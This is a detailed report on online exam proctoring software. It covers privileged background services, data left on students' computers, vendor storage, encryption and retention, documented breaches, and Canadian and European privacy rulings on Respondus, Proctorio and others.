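A proctoring extension works inside the browser and normally stops when the browser closes. A background service runs under the operating system, so Windows can start it when the computer starts, before anyone signs in, and keep it running after the student closes the exam program. A service can therefore collect data at any time, and a student can easily forget it's there.

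### What the extra privileges allow

An ordinary Windows program has the rights of the person who opens it. A student's word processor can change that student's documents, but it can't change protected system settings or open files in a flatmate's account on the same computer. A service often runs under a system account with about the same powers as an administrator, so it can do both. The student has to approve this only once, during installation.

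System privileges matter more for controlling the computer than for reading the student's own essays and photos, which any Windows program the student opens can usually read anyway. In Windows, pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete opens a screen where the student can switch user, sign out or start Task Manager, a tool for viewing and closing programs. To remove these options, software has to change protected entries in the Registry, where Windows stores its settings. The *User Manual SEB for Windows (from Version 1.8)*, the guide to the free, open-source lockdown browser Safe Exam Browser, calls a background service "indispensable" for this.

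Apple's operating systems provide more of the locking themselves. According to the App Store page *SafeExamBrowser*, the iPad version of Safe Exam Browser uses a single-app mode built into the operating system and can end it automatically once the student submits the exam. On a Mac, the student doesn't need an administrator password to start Safe Exam Browser for the first time. The system privileges a vendor needs therefore depend partly on what Microsoft or Apple already provides.

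### Four programs for law exams

Burgess and colleagues did the most detailed study of what such services do. To choose which programs to examine, they checked the websites of 180 leading US law schools and contacted administrators, then did the same for every state bar exam. Four programs covered all the remote bar exams and 165 of the law schools, or 93% of the 177 schools with a known answer (two didn't reply and one had closed). They presumably included ILG Exam360 because bar exams used it.

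The researchers reverse-engineered the Windows versions, which means that they analysed the programs' code and watched what the programs did. All four programs closed forbidden software during an exam, but they differed in other ways:

| Program | Law schools | Cut off the internet | Took screenshots | After a normal exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examplify | 99 (55%) | Yes | No | Service kept running |
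| Exam4 | 52 (29%) | Yes | No | Service stopped |
| Electronic Blue Book | 13 (7.2%) | No | No | Nothing kept running |
| ILG Exam360 | 1 (0.56%) | Yes | Yes | Service stopped |

Examplify's service ran constantly, even when the student hadn't opened Examplify. It wrote a list of running applications to a debugging file, which helps developers find faults. Once the student opened Examplify, the software uploaded this file periodically, so the vendor could receive a record from before the exam. The service also regularly contacted the vendor's server to check for updates and install them.

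A list of applications can be revealing even though it contains no documents or messages. It might show that a student uses a screen reader because of poor eyesight, or a program made for members of a particular church. Burgess and colleagues didn't examine the vendors' servers, so they couldn't tell what ExamSoft, which makes Examplify, did with the logs.

All four programs cleared the clipboard before the exam without first saving its contents. None captured the student's browser traffic or redirected it to the vendor.

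Students could defeat the protections in all four programs, not just the virtual-machine checks. Because these protections are imperfect during an exam, they are a poor justification for running a privileged service all year.

### Which functions need to outlast the exam

Vendors have a reasonable case for restricting the computer. In *Responding to Senators* (2021), Vos, then ExamSoft's chief executive, argued that Examplify protects exams by limiting the device rather than monitoring the student's surroundings. If a student can't open other programs or reach the internet, the institution has less reason to film their bedroom. ExamSoft also sells camera monitoring, but as an optional extra.

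Most of the functions that vendors give to a service are useful only while the student is taking the exam:

| Function | Case for it | How long it needs to run |
|---|---|---|
| Watching programs | Finds notes or chat programs open behind the exam | From just before the exam until the end |
| Closing programs | Stops the student from using them | During the exam |
| Cutting off the internet | Prevents searches and the use of chatbots | During the exam |
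| Taking screenshots | Gives a reviewer evidence | During the exam |
| Restoring settings | Returns the computer to normal, even after a crash | Until the settings are back |
| Uploading answers | Saves an exam that ended without a connection | Until the upload finishes |
| Updating the software | Avoids a long download on exam day | Can wait until the student opens the program |

Uploading answers may be the best reason for a service to keep running after the exam. Examplify cuts off the internet during the exam, so the answers stay on the laptop until it reconnects. If the Wi-Fi fails then, the student may be glad that the service uploads them automatically later. But the service could stop as soon as the upload finishes.

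Another good reason for a background service is to restore settings, because a program that has crashed can't undo its own changes. Safe Exam Browser remembers the student's original settings and puts them back when the student quits. If it crashes, the settings return when the student next starts and properly quits the browser, or when they uninstall it. Restarting the computer should also work, but the developers warn that on some Windows installations it doesn't. A service that keeps running after the exam program stops protects the student here, but it only needs to do so for minutes.

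The case for constant updating is weaker. Automatic updates fix security flaws without relying on students to remember, but those flaws are more dangerous if the service is always running. A vendor could instead ask students to open the program a few days before the exam and install any updates then.

None of these functions requires a record of what a student runs between exams.

### Collection outside the exam

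ExamSoft says its software records which other apps and websites are running during an exam, but doesn't capture their content. It also says the software may run in the background at other times to install updates or upload exams. Neither statement mentions the log of applications from before an exam that Burgess and colleagues found. ExamSoft may have changed the software since, or may not have thought a debugging file worth mentioning.

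Examplify's background service evidently still starts with the computer, since ExamSoft's help page on service errors tells Windows users to check that "Examplify Service" is set to "Automatic". ExamSoft's privacy policy also still says that the company has to access and sometimes modify "device system files". In 2022, Burgess and colleagues objected that this statement puts no real limit on what Examplify may do.

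Exams might account for very little of such a service's running time. Suppose a law student installs it at the start of a three-year degree, uses the laptop for six hours a day on 1,000 days, and takes 30 four-hour exams. The exams take up 120 of the 6,000 hours, or 2%. Even light logging during the other 98% could give the vendor more information about the student's private life than about the exams.

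Other vendors say their software stops when the exam ends. Meazure Learning's *Guardian Browser Myth Busters* says that Guardian Browser can apply its security settings only during an active proctoring session. During a session, Guardian scans for video-calling, remote-access and writing programs, and according to Meazure's *Unpermitted Applications* page it monitors "hundreds of additional processes and applications". The institution decides which to forbid. Meazure doesn't say in these pages whether Guardian installs a background service, so an institution would have to ask the company or test the browser.

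Honorlock normally needs only a browser extension. A limited number of institutions also require an application that detects and closes forbidden programs, according to Honorlock's *Test Taker Privacy Statement*. Honorlock says it stops collecting data from the computer once the student clicks "end proctoring". The statement doesn't cover what happens if the student shuts the laptop instead, so it's worth telling students to click the button.

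Browser extensions have an advantage over background services with system privileges. Proctorio (2020) argued that its software had limited access to the computer because it ran only during an exam and inside a sandbox, the restricted environment in which a browser runs extensions. That argument is weaker for exams that now require Proctorio's separate Companion app.

OnVUE, the testing company Pearson VUE's application for exams at home, shows that software can have extensive access without staying active. Candidates have to start it themselves after downloading it, because Pearson VUE doesn't let it run automatically "for security reasons". It then tries to close other applications. Pearson VUE's *OnVUE Technical Requirements* (2023) adds that OnVUE may need permission for Automation and Input Monitoring. On a Mac, these permissions let a program control other programs and detect what someone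 types or clicks in them. They normally last until the user withdraws them, but a program can use them only while it's running.

Respondus describes the data it collects but doesn't say which background services keep running. Its *LockDown Browser Privacy Policy Supplement* (2026) lists three cases in which LockDown Browser, used without Monitor, processes a student's personal data. In one, the student asks for technical help and emails log files to Respondus, which may keep the data for five years. In another, the student leaves an exam early and gives a reason.

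In the remaining case, when Respondus suspects tampering, it processes the student's name, identification numbers, course and exam, informs the institution, and may restrict the student's use of the browser. A restriction could be serious for a student with other exams that week, and Respondus gives no figure for how often its suspicions are wrong. Respondus doesn't mention a background service in the supplement, but that doesn't rule one out.

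Universities often pass on assurances about background activity without describing any test. OUM, for example, tells students that Honorlock doesn't "stay active in the background". A university could check this by installing the software on a spare laptop, taking a mock exam, restarting the laptop, and recording for a week which services run and what data they send.

### A larger target for attackers

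A privileged service can be a risk even if the vendor never misuses it. An attacker who exploits a security flaw in an ordinary program usually gets the same rights as the student, but a flaw in a privileged service may give the attacker control of the whole computer, including other people's accounts and the antivirus software. A service that runs constantly is exposed to attack for longer, and one that installs its own updates also depends on the vendor to keep the update system secure.

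Burgess and colleagues point out that experts advise against giving this much access even to third-party antivirus software. They exaggerate when they write that some features of proctoring software otherwise appear only in malware, since employers' device-management tools and parental controls also monitor and close programs. But employers usually install such tools on computers they own, whereas a student's laptop may contain ten years of family photos and tax records.

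Antivirus software can mistake an exam lockdown for an attack, since malware may also disable Task Manager. According to the *Safe Exam Browser FAQ* from Trelson, an exam platform, antivirus software may flag the lockdown as suspicious and stop the browser before it has fully started. Trelson suggests turning off the antivirus software temporarily and, if that helps, setting a permanent exception for the browser's folder. ExamSoft also suggests turning off antivirus software temporarily if Examplify won't start, but leaves the decision to the user.

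This advice helps a student whose exam is about to begin, but it leaves the computer less protected. The student may forget to switch the antivirus software back on, and a permanent exception remains after the last exam. The advice also shouldn't often be needed. In Safe Exam Browser's tests of antivirus versions from February 2019, 16 products worked with the browser and only one didn't work at all.

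Software that a student keeps between exams also needs security updates. ProctorU's *How to Install the Guardian Browser on Windows* recommends keeping Guardian installed for as long as the student needs it, and Meazure suggests that students can also use it for ordinary browsing. Guardian uses the Electron framework, which is built on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is also based. Meazure says that Guardian is as secure as Chrome because Electron "also powers" Chrome, but Chrome does not run on Electron. When Chromium's developers fix a flaw, Guardian's users are protected only after Meazure releases a new version and the users install it.

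### What remains on the computer

Burgess and colleagues say students are probably unaware that some services stay on the computer after the exam. Universities put a lot of work into helping students install proctoring software, and the researchers recommend that they put as much work into helping students remove it.

Removing Examplify can take several steps. The uninstaller in newer versions deletes one of the program's folders automatically. ExamSoft's *Examplify* removal page then tells Windows users to rename another folder "Examplify.old", which keeps its contents. This makes sense for someone who is about to reinstall and might otherwise lose an exam, but not for someone who has finished their degree. Creighton University's *Uninstalling ExamSoft* lists four folders and a settings file for Windows users to delete by hand. Creighton says this requires administrator rights, so a student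 with a work laptop may need help from their employer.

Safe Exam Browser also leaves two folders behind. According to the manual for an older Windows version, one of them can contain settings, logs and browser session data, and users can delete it. By default, the browser clears its stored web pages when the student quits. The leftover files are probably harmless on a student's own laptop, but the next person to use a shared computer might be able to read them.

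Restrictions left in place after an exam can cause more trouble than leftover files. Binghamton University's *Unable to Exit Examplify/Examsoft* page directs students to a repair guide if they find a black screen, no Task Manager or no power options after an exam. NABP, the US association of pharmacy boards, warns on its *Students > Secure Browser* page that some security features may continue to affect a computer after the exam, and suggests uninstalling the browser after each attempt.

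LockDown Browser can apparently cause similar trouble. *Respondus lockdown browser messed up my PC* (Anonymous, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support site, describes restarting a computer after the browser crashed. Task Manager no longer worked, and the power menu offered only "lock". One anonymous post can't show how common this is. UCA's *How do I uninstall or remove LockDown Browser?*, a university help page, tells students to open and quit the browser once more before removing it, probably so that it can restore their settings. Someone who uninstalls it straight after a crash might miss that step.

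On a phone, special privileges can make an app harder to remove. Constructor, another proctoring vendor, gives its Android app administrator rights so that students can't get around the restrictions. Constructor's *How to uninstall the mobile app on Android* warns that the app will reappear after being removed in the usual way unless the student first deactivates it in the phone's list of administrator apps. Constructor has a reason to make removal difficult during an exam, but not afterwards.

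The instructions also have the student turn on USB debugging, a developer setting that lets a connected computer control parts of the phone, but they don't include a step for turning it off. A student who follows them exactly removes the app but leaves the phone more open to control by a connected computer than it was before.

Other vendors say their software leaves less on students' computers. According to Drouin's *Understanding the SecureSession App*, SmarterProctoring's app closes forbidden programs, detects virtual machines and temporarily disables screen sharing. The vendor says students can uninstall it after the exam and that it leaves no files on the computer. ProctorU, which also uses LogMeIn Rescue for remote access, says the download should delete itself after the session. Both companies would still need to show that their software restores every setting it changes.

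According to the *Exam Laptop Guide* from Seetec, a training provider, candidates can run OnVUE without installing it, so it may leave little behind. Seetec's own exam laptops reset themselves after every restart, which removes anything a vendor installs, even if the vendor's uninstaller is poor. These laptops also contain no private files.

Burgess and colleagues want universities to offer students either a computer for the exam or a paper version with a live proctor. Lending laptops costs money, and students who live far from campus would need theirs delivered. But a university that already lends laptops to students who can't afford one could also lend them to students who don't want a vendor to have administrator access to their own.

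## Storage, access, reuse and data breaches

After an exam, the recordings, ID pictures and logs usually go to servers the vendor rents from a large cloud company. Access to them depends mainly on who holds the encryption key. Keeping them longer increases the number of students a breach can affect.

### Where the data goes

Honorlock stores exam data with Amazon Web Services. Verificient, the company behind Proctortrack, uses Amazon and Google. It keeps data for Canadian institutions in Canada and data for European institutions in the EU. Proctorio uses Microsoft Azure and lets the institution choose the region.

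Storing data in the student's own country does not necessarily prevent access from abroad. In its policy for the University of Toronto, Verificient says it may let employees in other countries open the data. The laws of those countries then apply too, including any that require disclosure to the government.

One exam can also leave data in several places. With Proctorio's Instant ID, the payments company Stripe holds the ID picture and selfie, and Proctorio shows them to the institution's reviewers without saving a copy. If a student asks for help, the companies that run Proctorio's support chat and email may hold the student's name and email address.

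### Encryption and who holds the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Honorlock, Verificient and ProctorExam's *Our commitment to your privacy* describe encrypted storage. This protects students if someone steals a disk, but it doesn't keep out the vendor's own staff if the vendor has the key. Honorlock encrypts the files on the server, and employees can open them if their job requires it. The University of Iowa tells students that essential Honorlock staff have access for quality control and support.

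Proctorio uses end-to-end encryption, which it calls "Zero-Knowledge Encryption". The student's browser encrypts the recording before uploading it, and Proctorio stores a file it can't read. The key stays in the institution's learning management system, where an approved reviewer can open the recording. If this works as described, someone who copied everything on Proctorio's servers couldn't watch the recordings. But taking over an instructor's account would probably give an attacker access to recordings of that instructor's students.

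The institution controls who can watch an exam or its recording, and this may include Proctorio's staff, despite the company's statement that it cannot see recordings. If an institution hires Proctorio's live proctors, they watch the exam as it happens and can record it. A support agent can request webcam pictures if the software fails to find a student's face three times. In 2021, Proctorio sold a service in which its employees reviewed recordings for the institution, and under the current notice, institutions can still grant the company access to personal data.

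Proctorio's encryption may not cover everything stored with the recording. In the Australian National University's assessment of Proctorio, Bergin lists the encrypted recordings separately from the web addresses a student visited during the exam, details of their processor and memory, and most of their IP address. Another company, MaxMind, continuously received IP addresses to work out students' locations.

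Proctorio lets customers check its claims by viewing the results of its security tests under a confidentiality agreement or by arranging their own audit.

### The Australian National University's second assessment

A privacy impact assessment can go out of date even when an institution keeps using the same product. The university adopted Proctorio in March 2020 after only a brief look at the market, because it needed remote exams quickly. When the contract came up for renewal in May 2022, Proctorio supplied new information about where data went and how the company stored it. The university was also changing its retention process and its staff's access to recordings, so Bergin had to update the assessment.

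In the new version, lecturers, tutors and some support staff can view recordings, but the registrar's office gets only an extract with the student's face and ID. The system also logs who viewed or changed what. Students who use a card other than their student ID are advised to cover the details the university doesn't need.

The university keeps recordings for 18 months, as long as it keeps written exam scripts. This is convenient for appeals, but recordings are more intrusive than scripts because they can show a student's bedroom. Until July 2022, the 18 months ran from the last attempt in the gradebook, so one student's late exam could presumably delay the deletion of everyone's recordings. Since then, each attempt has had its own period.

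The assessment contradicts itself about personal data. Bergin lists students' names, faces and ID numbers among the information captured, but answers "not applicable" to a question about how students can see or correct their data, saying that Proctorio's system holds no personal information. Bergin may have answered this way because Proctorio receives only coded user IDs and encrypted recordings. But the university can decrypt the recordings, so it still holds personal data, and students who want to see their recordings need to know how to ask.

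### How long vendors keep data

The four vendors' notices differ most in how specific they are:

| | Honorlock | Proctorio | Verificient (Toronto) | ProctorExam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor staff with access | Those whose job requires it | None, unless the institution allows it | Those who need it to provide the service | Those the institution authorises |
| Recordings | Institution decides, up to 3 years after last use | Institution decides | 180 days by default | No period given |
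| ID and face data | No separate period given | With Instant ID, up to 24 hours after the exam or one year, depending on the licence | One year by default for the identity profile | No period given |
| What remains after deletion | Not stated | Coded user, exam and course IDs, date, length and rough location | Anonymous session details | Not stated |

Honorlock's three-year limit is still in force, and its current notice is dated September 2022. The limit is in the clause on face detection, so it isn't clear whether it also covers other data, such as chat transcripts. The three years restart each time the student uses Honorlock. If a student takes their first Honorlock exam in September 2026 and their last in May 2030, the company could keep the first recording until May 2033. That is the maximum; Iowa gives students a standard period of 365 days.

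Western University tells students that Proctortrack deletes exam data after 180 days and profiles after 365, which matches Verificient's defaults. ExamSoft keeps biometric data for up to a year, but warns that the institution may keep it longer, for instance to investigate an exam.

The longer a university keeps exam recordings, the more of them a breach could expose. A university that records 20,000 exams a year, spread evenly, has about 3,300 recordings in storage at any time if it deletes them after 60 days, about 9,900 if it deletes them after 180 days, and 30,000 if it keeps them for 18 months. Most of these recordings will never be part of a misconduct case, so an institution could delete unflagged ones early and keep only those under dispute.

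### What deletion covers

When an institution approves a student's deletion request, Proctorio also starts deletion at the ID-checking company, which can take several days. If the browser extension holds an encrypted copy of the ID, it deletes that copy and its keys.

Proctorio keeps coded user, exam and course IDs for billing and usage statistics, but doesn't say for how long. It calls this data both "de-identified" and "pseudonymized". The second term is more accurate, because a code that stays the same for one student could still link that student's exams. Verificient says the data it keeps is anonymous, and that it can't delete copies an institution may have exported.

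Proctorio keeps an institution's data for up to 30 days after their agreement ends, unless the institution or the law requires something else. Honorlock, Verificient and Proctorio may each pass students' data to a new owner if they are acquired, though Proctorio says the recordings would remain encrypted.

### Reuse by the vendor and others

US senators asked Proctorio whether it used students' data for anything beyond proctoring, including training its algorithms. In January 2021, Proctorio replied that it used the data only to authorise and proctor exams and to comply with the law, apart from de-identified data used for billing and usage figures. This seems to exclude training, although Proctorio didn't mention it.

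Other vendors' policies allow broader uses of data. Verificient may use personal data to "provide, improve, and develop" its services, which could include training a model, although the policy doesn't mention that. ExamSoft may anonymise, combine or de-identify biometric data and use the result to improve its software or create new products. That wording could cover both an average error rate, which reveals nothing about any one student, and a face template with the name removed, which still describes someone's face.

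There is a reasonable case for reusing some exam recordings. Software that has trouble finding darker-skinned faces needs better data, and real exams show the lighting and webcams that students have. But students who need to pass a course can't easily refuse, and vendors could pay volunteers for such recordings instead. Ontario's privacy commissioner objected to Respondus reusing recordings without students' consent.

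Students often can't tell which uses of their data a proctoring contract permits. Honorlock may use data in any way its agreement with the institution approves, and a student may never see that agreement. Toronto's arrangement is better because its contract confirms Verificient's published Proctortrack policy, which takes precedence over anything else the company publishes.

Honorlock, Proctorio and Verificient may all disclose data when the law requires it. Verificient may also do so to limit its own legal liability. Proctorio could hand over an encrypted recording, but nobody could watch it without the institution's key, so the institution would at least have a chance to object.

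### Documented breaches

In the summer of 2020, a user called ShinyHunters apparently published a database of ProctorU accounts online. Have I Been Pwned (2020), a site where people can check whether a breach exposed their data, dates the theft to June and counts about 444,500 accounts. According to the University of Alaska's *21 alaska.edu emails found in ProctorU data breach*, the records included names, email and home addresses, phone numbers and hashed passwords. Attackers have to guess hashed passwords, so weak ones were at greater risk.

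ProctorU told AUSCERT (2020), an Australian cybersecurity organisation, that it learned of the leak on 27 July. It said the data it had analysed was at least five years old and didn't come from its active servers. Hackread's *Online exam tool ProctorU admits breach after hackers leak its database* reports that, after its investigation, ProctorU said only people with accounts from March 2015 or earlier were affected and the records contained no government IDs or exam recordings.

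It isn't clear how the attacker got in. But if the theft happened in 2020, an old copy of the database had survived for more than five years, and deleting it would have prevented the leak. Memorial University's *ProctorU data breach* describes a new review of ProctorU's privacy policy and practices that raised no significant concerns. An institution whose vendor has had a breach should also ask whether the vendor has other forgotten copies.

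According to Proctortrack (2020), an intruder entered a company testing server on 13 October 2020, leaked part of the source code, disabled the marketing website and sent offensive emails that seemed to come from the company's support staff. The company suspended the service the next day and resumed it on 22 October.

Sources disagree about how many people's data leaked. Proctortrack announced that an audit by the security company Network Intelligence had found that the intruder accessed no personal data. But Privacy International's *Proctoring company data leak raises concerns* reports that more than 150 students' names and email addresses leaked. Some former users received the offensive emails, so the intruder evidently had some addresses, though perhaps from another source. Privacy International adds that Consumer Reports analysed the leaked code and found serious security problems, which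 Proctortrack disputed.

According to updates published by eCampusOntario, the company changed settings that the leaked code might have revealed and made its support emails harder to imitate. It also added a second login step to the dashboards of institutions that don't use a central university login. Before that, a stolen password was apparently enough to get into one of these dashboards.

Server security doesn't protect students from flaws in the proctoring software on their own computers. Dutch researchers disclosed one such flaw in Proctorio's browser extension. Because the extension has access to all websites, a flaw in it can put a student's email or bank account at risk as well as their exam.

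A more recent breach affected Turnitin, which also owns the proctoring products ExamSoft and ProctorExam. An intruder exploited flaws in its plagiarism-checking products and had access to some of its systems from 1 October to 23 November 2026, according to Caren (2026), in *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 30 November 2026*. The intruder may have obtained some users' names and email addresses. Turnitin says the proctoring products were not affected, but its investigation continues.

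Students may be the last to hear about such a breach. Turnitin informed institutions on 23 November and promised to send each affected institution a formal notice with details by 14 December. Institutions have until 8 January to ask Turnitin to notify people on their behalf. Proctorio also promises to notify the institution, which must then tell its students.

In another breach in 2026, hackers copied student records from Educational Testing Service, which runs California's school tests. Greig (2026) reports in *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* that the victims include some people who left school as long ago as 2006. The breach involved no proctoring data, but it shows the risk of keeping records for so long. The stolen data included disabilities and testing accommodations, which proctoring vendors may also learn about when a student needs different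 settings.

### Replacing a password, an ID or a face

Have I Been Pwned advises ProctorU users to change their password, which takes a minute and makes the stolen one useless on that site. Replacing a driver's licence takes longer and usually costs money. The new card may have a new number but has the same name and date of birth. A fraudster may still be able to use a picture of the old card, since many remote checks are poor at validating IDs.

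If only face templates leak, the vendor can change its software and compute new ones. But people cannot replace their faces, so a leaked photo or video stays useful to a fraudster for as long as the person looks roughly the same.

Proctoring vendors often store an ID picture together with a long video of the same person. Online identity checks rely on the same two things, so someone who stole them could try to impersonate that person. An institution can reduce this risk by deleting the ID picture once someone has checked it, even if it needs to keep the video for an appeal.

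## Privacy regulators and courts in Canada and Europe

Privacy regulators and courts in Canada and Europe have mostly accepted that universities may supervise exams online, but they disagree about how much data universities may collect to do so. Ontario's privacy commissioner found it lawful for a university to collect data through Respondus Monitor, while Italy's privacy authority fined a university €200,000 over its use of Respondus software.

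### Was the collection necessary at McMaster?

In February 2024, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario published what may be the most detailed public ruling on proctoring. A McMaster University student had complained in January 2021 but didn't want the university to learn their name, so the commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, opened an investigation on the office's own initiative.

Ontario law lets a public institution collect personal information if a statute expressly authorises the collection, or if it is for law enforcement or necessary to administer a lawful activity properly. McMaster relied on the act that gives its Senate the power to conduct exams. Kosseim held that the act doesn't expressly authorise the collection, because it doesn't mention personal information. But she found that the power to hold exams includes the power to supervise them, and that no law limits supervision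 to an exam hall. She therefore considered online proctoring a lawful activity, even after the pandemic.

Kosseim decided what was necessary using a test that Ontario's Court of Appeal set out in a 2007 case between Cash Converters and the city of Oshawa. The institution must show that it needs each kind of information, not just that the information would be helpful. If it can achieve its purpose another way, it must do so.

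LockDown Browser easily passed the privacy review. It normally collects little more than a student's name and course number, much as an invigilator would in an exam hall.

Monitor was harder to justify. Kosseim reasoned that it needs an ID to establish who is taking the exam, data about the face, posture, gaze and voice to produce flags, and recordings so that someone can check the flags. She found the collection lawful because each kind of data was "technically necessary".

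This is the weakest part of the ruling. The university's purpose was to supervise exams, not to run Monitor, and the Court of Appeal's test is whether there was another way to achieve that purpose. Nearly any product would pass if the only test were whether it collects what it needs to function. A university could use the same reasoning to justify software that records students' pulses to detect stress, since that software needs pulse data to work.

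At McMaster, people supervised 34 students over Zoom in 2020/21 and 32 in 2021/22 because these students had disability accommodations that exempted them from AI monitoring. McMaster could therefore hold at least some remote exams without automated analysis, though this doesn't show that Zoom would work for thousands of students.

McMaster told Commissioner Kosseim that it had reviewed recordings in only two cases, that they had been integral to proving misconduct in both, and that students cheat less when they know they may be watched. Two cases are few compared with the number of students recorded, although an effective deterrent would also lead to few cases. Kosseim reports the figure but doesn't appear to have weighed it in deciding what was necessary.

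Kosseim was clearly uneasy about the result. Monitor watches each student continuously, often at home, whereas a proctor in an exam hall watches many students in a neutral room and usually records nothing about individuals. In response to a draft of the report, McMaster claimed full discretion to use proctored online exams "irrespective of necessity". Kosseim rejected this because the legal requirement of necessity applies no matter how convenient or cheap the software is.

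### Reuse, notice and the contract

McMaster broke the law by letting Respondus use samples of the recordings to improve Monitor and share them with researchers it had hired. McMaster described this data as anonymised, but the commissioner treated it as personal data.

Ontario law allows a new use of personal information if the person consents or might reasonably have expected it. Kosseim thought students wouldn't expect their university to let a company use exam recordings for its own commercial purposes, and found no way for them to consent or opt out. Respondus had also said publicly that it didn't use data from the European Union, California and certain other regions for research or product improvement, so it could evidently provide the service without reusing recordings.

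The university's notice to students was inadequate too. McMaster had published a lot about Respondus, but students had to search several web pages to find out everything their data would be used for. The notice also lacked a phone number for questions, which McMaster added during the investigation.

The contract had some good terms. McMaster kept ownership of the data, and Respondus had to report security breaches, answer audit questions once a year and delete data on request. But Respondus didn't protect the sampled recordings as personal data, and Kosseim found nothing that required it to tell McMaster if the police or a government demanded a student's data. Without that warning, the university couldn't object in time.

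### Recommendations and McMaster's response

Kosseim's most urgent recommendation was for McMaster to get a written promise from Respondus to stop reusing recordings without students' consent. If the company didn't promptly agree, McMaster should stop using Monitor until it had a new contract. Kosseim also wanted Respondus to delete the university's data at least once a year, and McMaster to test whether uninstalling LockDown Browser removes it completely.

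Other recommendations went beyond what Ontario's privacy law required, because the province had no binding rules on public bodies' use of AI. McMaster was advised to assess the algorithm's likely effects, consult students from marginalised groups, find out where the training data came from, and give students an informal way to challenge a flag before a formal misconduct case begins.

Kosseim also recommended letting any student choose an in-person exam instead. McMaster already made arrangements for students with registered disabilities. Giving everyone the choice would also help students who worry that the software won't detect a dark-skinned face, or who don't want to film their bedroom, without requiring them to prove anything.

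By 1 November 2024, McMaster had implemented the recommendations to the satisfaction of Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, who closed the file. But the commissioner couldn't have forced the university to act. In *AI on campus*, Commissioner Kosseim writes that the office could issue only recommendations, calls relying on institutions' goodwill inadequate, and asks the province for a stronger law.

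### What European data protection law requires

European authorities can impose fines. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in every member state and in Iceland, but national authorities and courts interpret it differently. Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues (2023), in *From data subjects to data suspects*, compared eight decisions on proctoring. None of these cases reported software that used facial recognition to authenticate students or ended an exam by itself. These are the main requirements the universities had to meet:

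| Requirement | Question about a proctored exam |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a ground listed in the GDPR, such as performing a public task, cover the monitoring? |
| Necessity and proportionality | Does the exam need this much data, or would something less intrusive work? |
| Sensitive data | If the data reveals health, ethnicity or religion, or is biometric data used to identify someone, does a special exception apply? |
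| Information | Do students know what the software records, how it judges them and how long the data is kept? |
| Transfers | If the data leaves Europe, does it remain protected? |

Most authorities and courts accepted that holding exams and awarding valid degrees is a public task, even for a private university. The Icelandic authority instead relied on the university's legitimate interest in fair exams. On either basis, the university had to show that the monitoring was necessary.

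Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people are free to refuse, and a student who needs to pass an exam usually isn't. The Icelandic and Portuguese authorities both rejected consent as a basis for proctoring.

An alternative might make consent more meaningful, but only if the student can use it. In the Icelandic case, the university offered places on campus, but the student who complained couldn't accept one because his wife was a suspected Covid contact. She had a medical consultation by video while he took the exam at home, and he feared that the software had recorded it. The authority thought this unlikely and dismissed the point on procedural grounds.

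### The fine for Bocconi University

The Italian data protection authority fined Bocconi, a private university in Milan, in September 2021. EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021) reports that Bocconi had told students too little about how it used their data and had no legal basis for processing their biometric data. The case began with a student's complaint, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

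The authority found that the software made a face template from the video and used it to check that the student was present and to detect unusual behaviour. Giannopoulou and colleagues explain that Italian law treats all biometric data as sensitive, and that no Italian law allowed a university to process it to protect exams. Better security could not have made the processing lawful, and deleting the template immediately probably wouldn't have either, because making one already counts as processing.

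The authority also regarded the flags as profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's behaviour. Profiling could lead to serious consequences, such as an invalid exam, so the authority wanted a specific law that dealt with those risks. It thought the software generated more information about behaviour than a valid exam strictly needed. Bocconi planned to keep the data for five years and cut this to one year during the proceedings, but the authority still found one year excessive.

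Bocconi's privacy notice contained vague phrases and links that didn't lead to the right page. It didn't specify how long each type of data would be kept or properly explain transfers outside the EU. The authority also found that the transfers themselves breached the rules.

The final fine may have been smaller. *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026), an article by the proctoring vendor Constructor Tech, puts the reduced amount at €150,000.

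On 29 January 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined eCampus University €50,000 for using facial recognition to verify that students took part in online courses, according to MLex's *Italian university receives €50,000 fine for data protection violation* (2026). The case didn't concern exams, but a university that wants to match faces at the start of an exam would also need a legal basis.

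### The University of Amsterdam in court

Students had less success in the Netherlands. In May 2020, the University of Amsterdam's board approved Proctorio for the duration of the Covid crisis, and only for exams with no suitable alternative. Two student councils and a student asked a court to stop its use. The university had first relied on its legitimate interests as the legal basis, but at the hearing it argued that exams were a public task, and the court accepted this.

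The district court refused the order in June 2020. Erasmus Magazine's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software* reports that nobody watched students live, and that invigilators could open the data only after the software detected significantly abnormal behaviour. The data was encrypted, and the system deleted it automatically after 30 days.

The students appealed to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and lost again in June 2021. Eskens (2021) reproduces much of the judgment and comments on it in *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021*. The university argued that open-book exams, essays and oral exams couldn't replace tests of factual knowledge, and that without supervision students could share answers in WhatsApp groups. The court agreed that proctoring was necessary for these reasons.

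The students proposed alternatives including an honour code, strict time limits, different questions for each student, open questions with a plagiarism check, and live supervision over Zoom. The court replied that they hadn't shown a workable and sufficiently secure alternative for every kind of exam. They also hadn't named any exam for which the university had used Proctorio when an alternative was available. This was a demanding standard, since the university knew far more about its exams than the students did.

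The students also suggested recording only occasionally or blurring part of the picture, but the court thought this would make it harder to establish afterwards whether someone had cheated. It dismissed the students' concerns about facial recognition and eye tracking because they had no concrete evidence that the software did either.

Room scans were a closer question. The university said it had replaced them with a scan of the desk, but the students produced a screenshot from September 2020 showing an instruction to scan the whole room. The court treated this as an isolated incident, although it acknowledged that the university hadn't always communicated clearly.

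Both sides agreed that Proctorio interfered with the students' right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court considered the interference proportionate because higher education had to continue during the pandemic.

Eskens thinks the court was too quick to treat online supervision like an ordinary written exam. An invigilator in an exam hall observes students' behaviour broadly, while Proctorio continuously monitors the webcam, microphone, screen, mouse and keyboard in a private room. Eskens adds that the university weakened its case by stressing factual knowledge, which should be central in only a few first-year courses. On that view, proctoring wasn't necessary for most of a degree. But Eskens also finds several of the students' arguments weak and doubts that a stronger privacy argument would have won.

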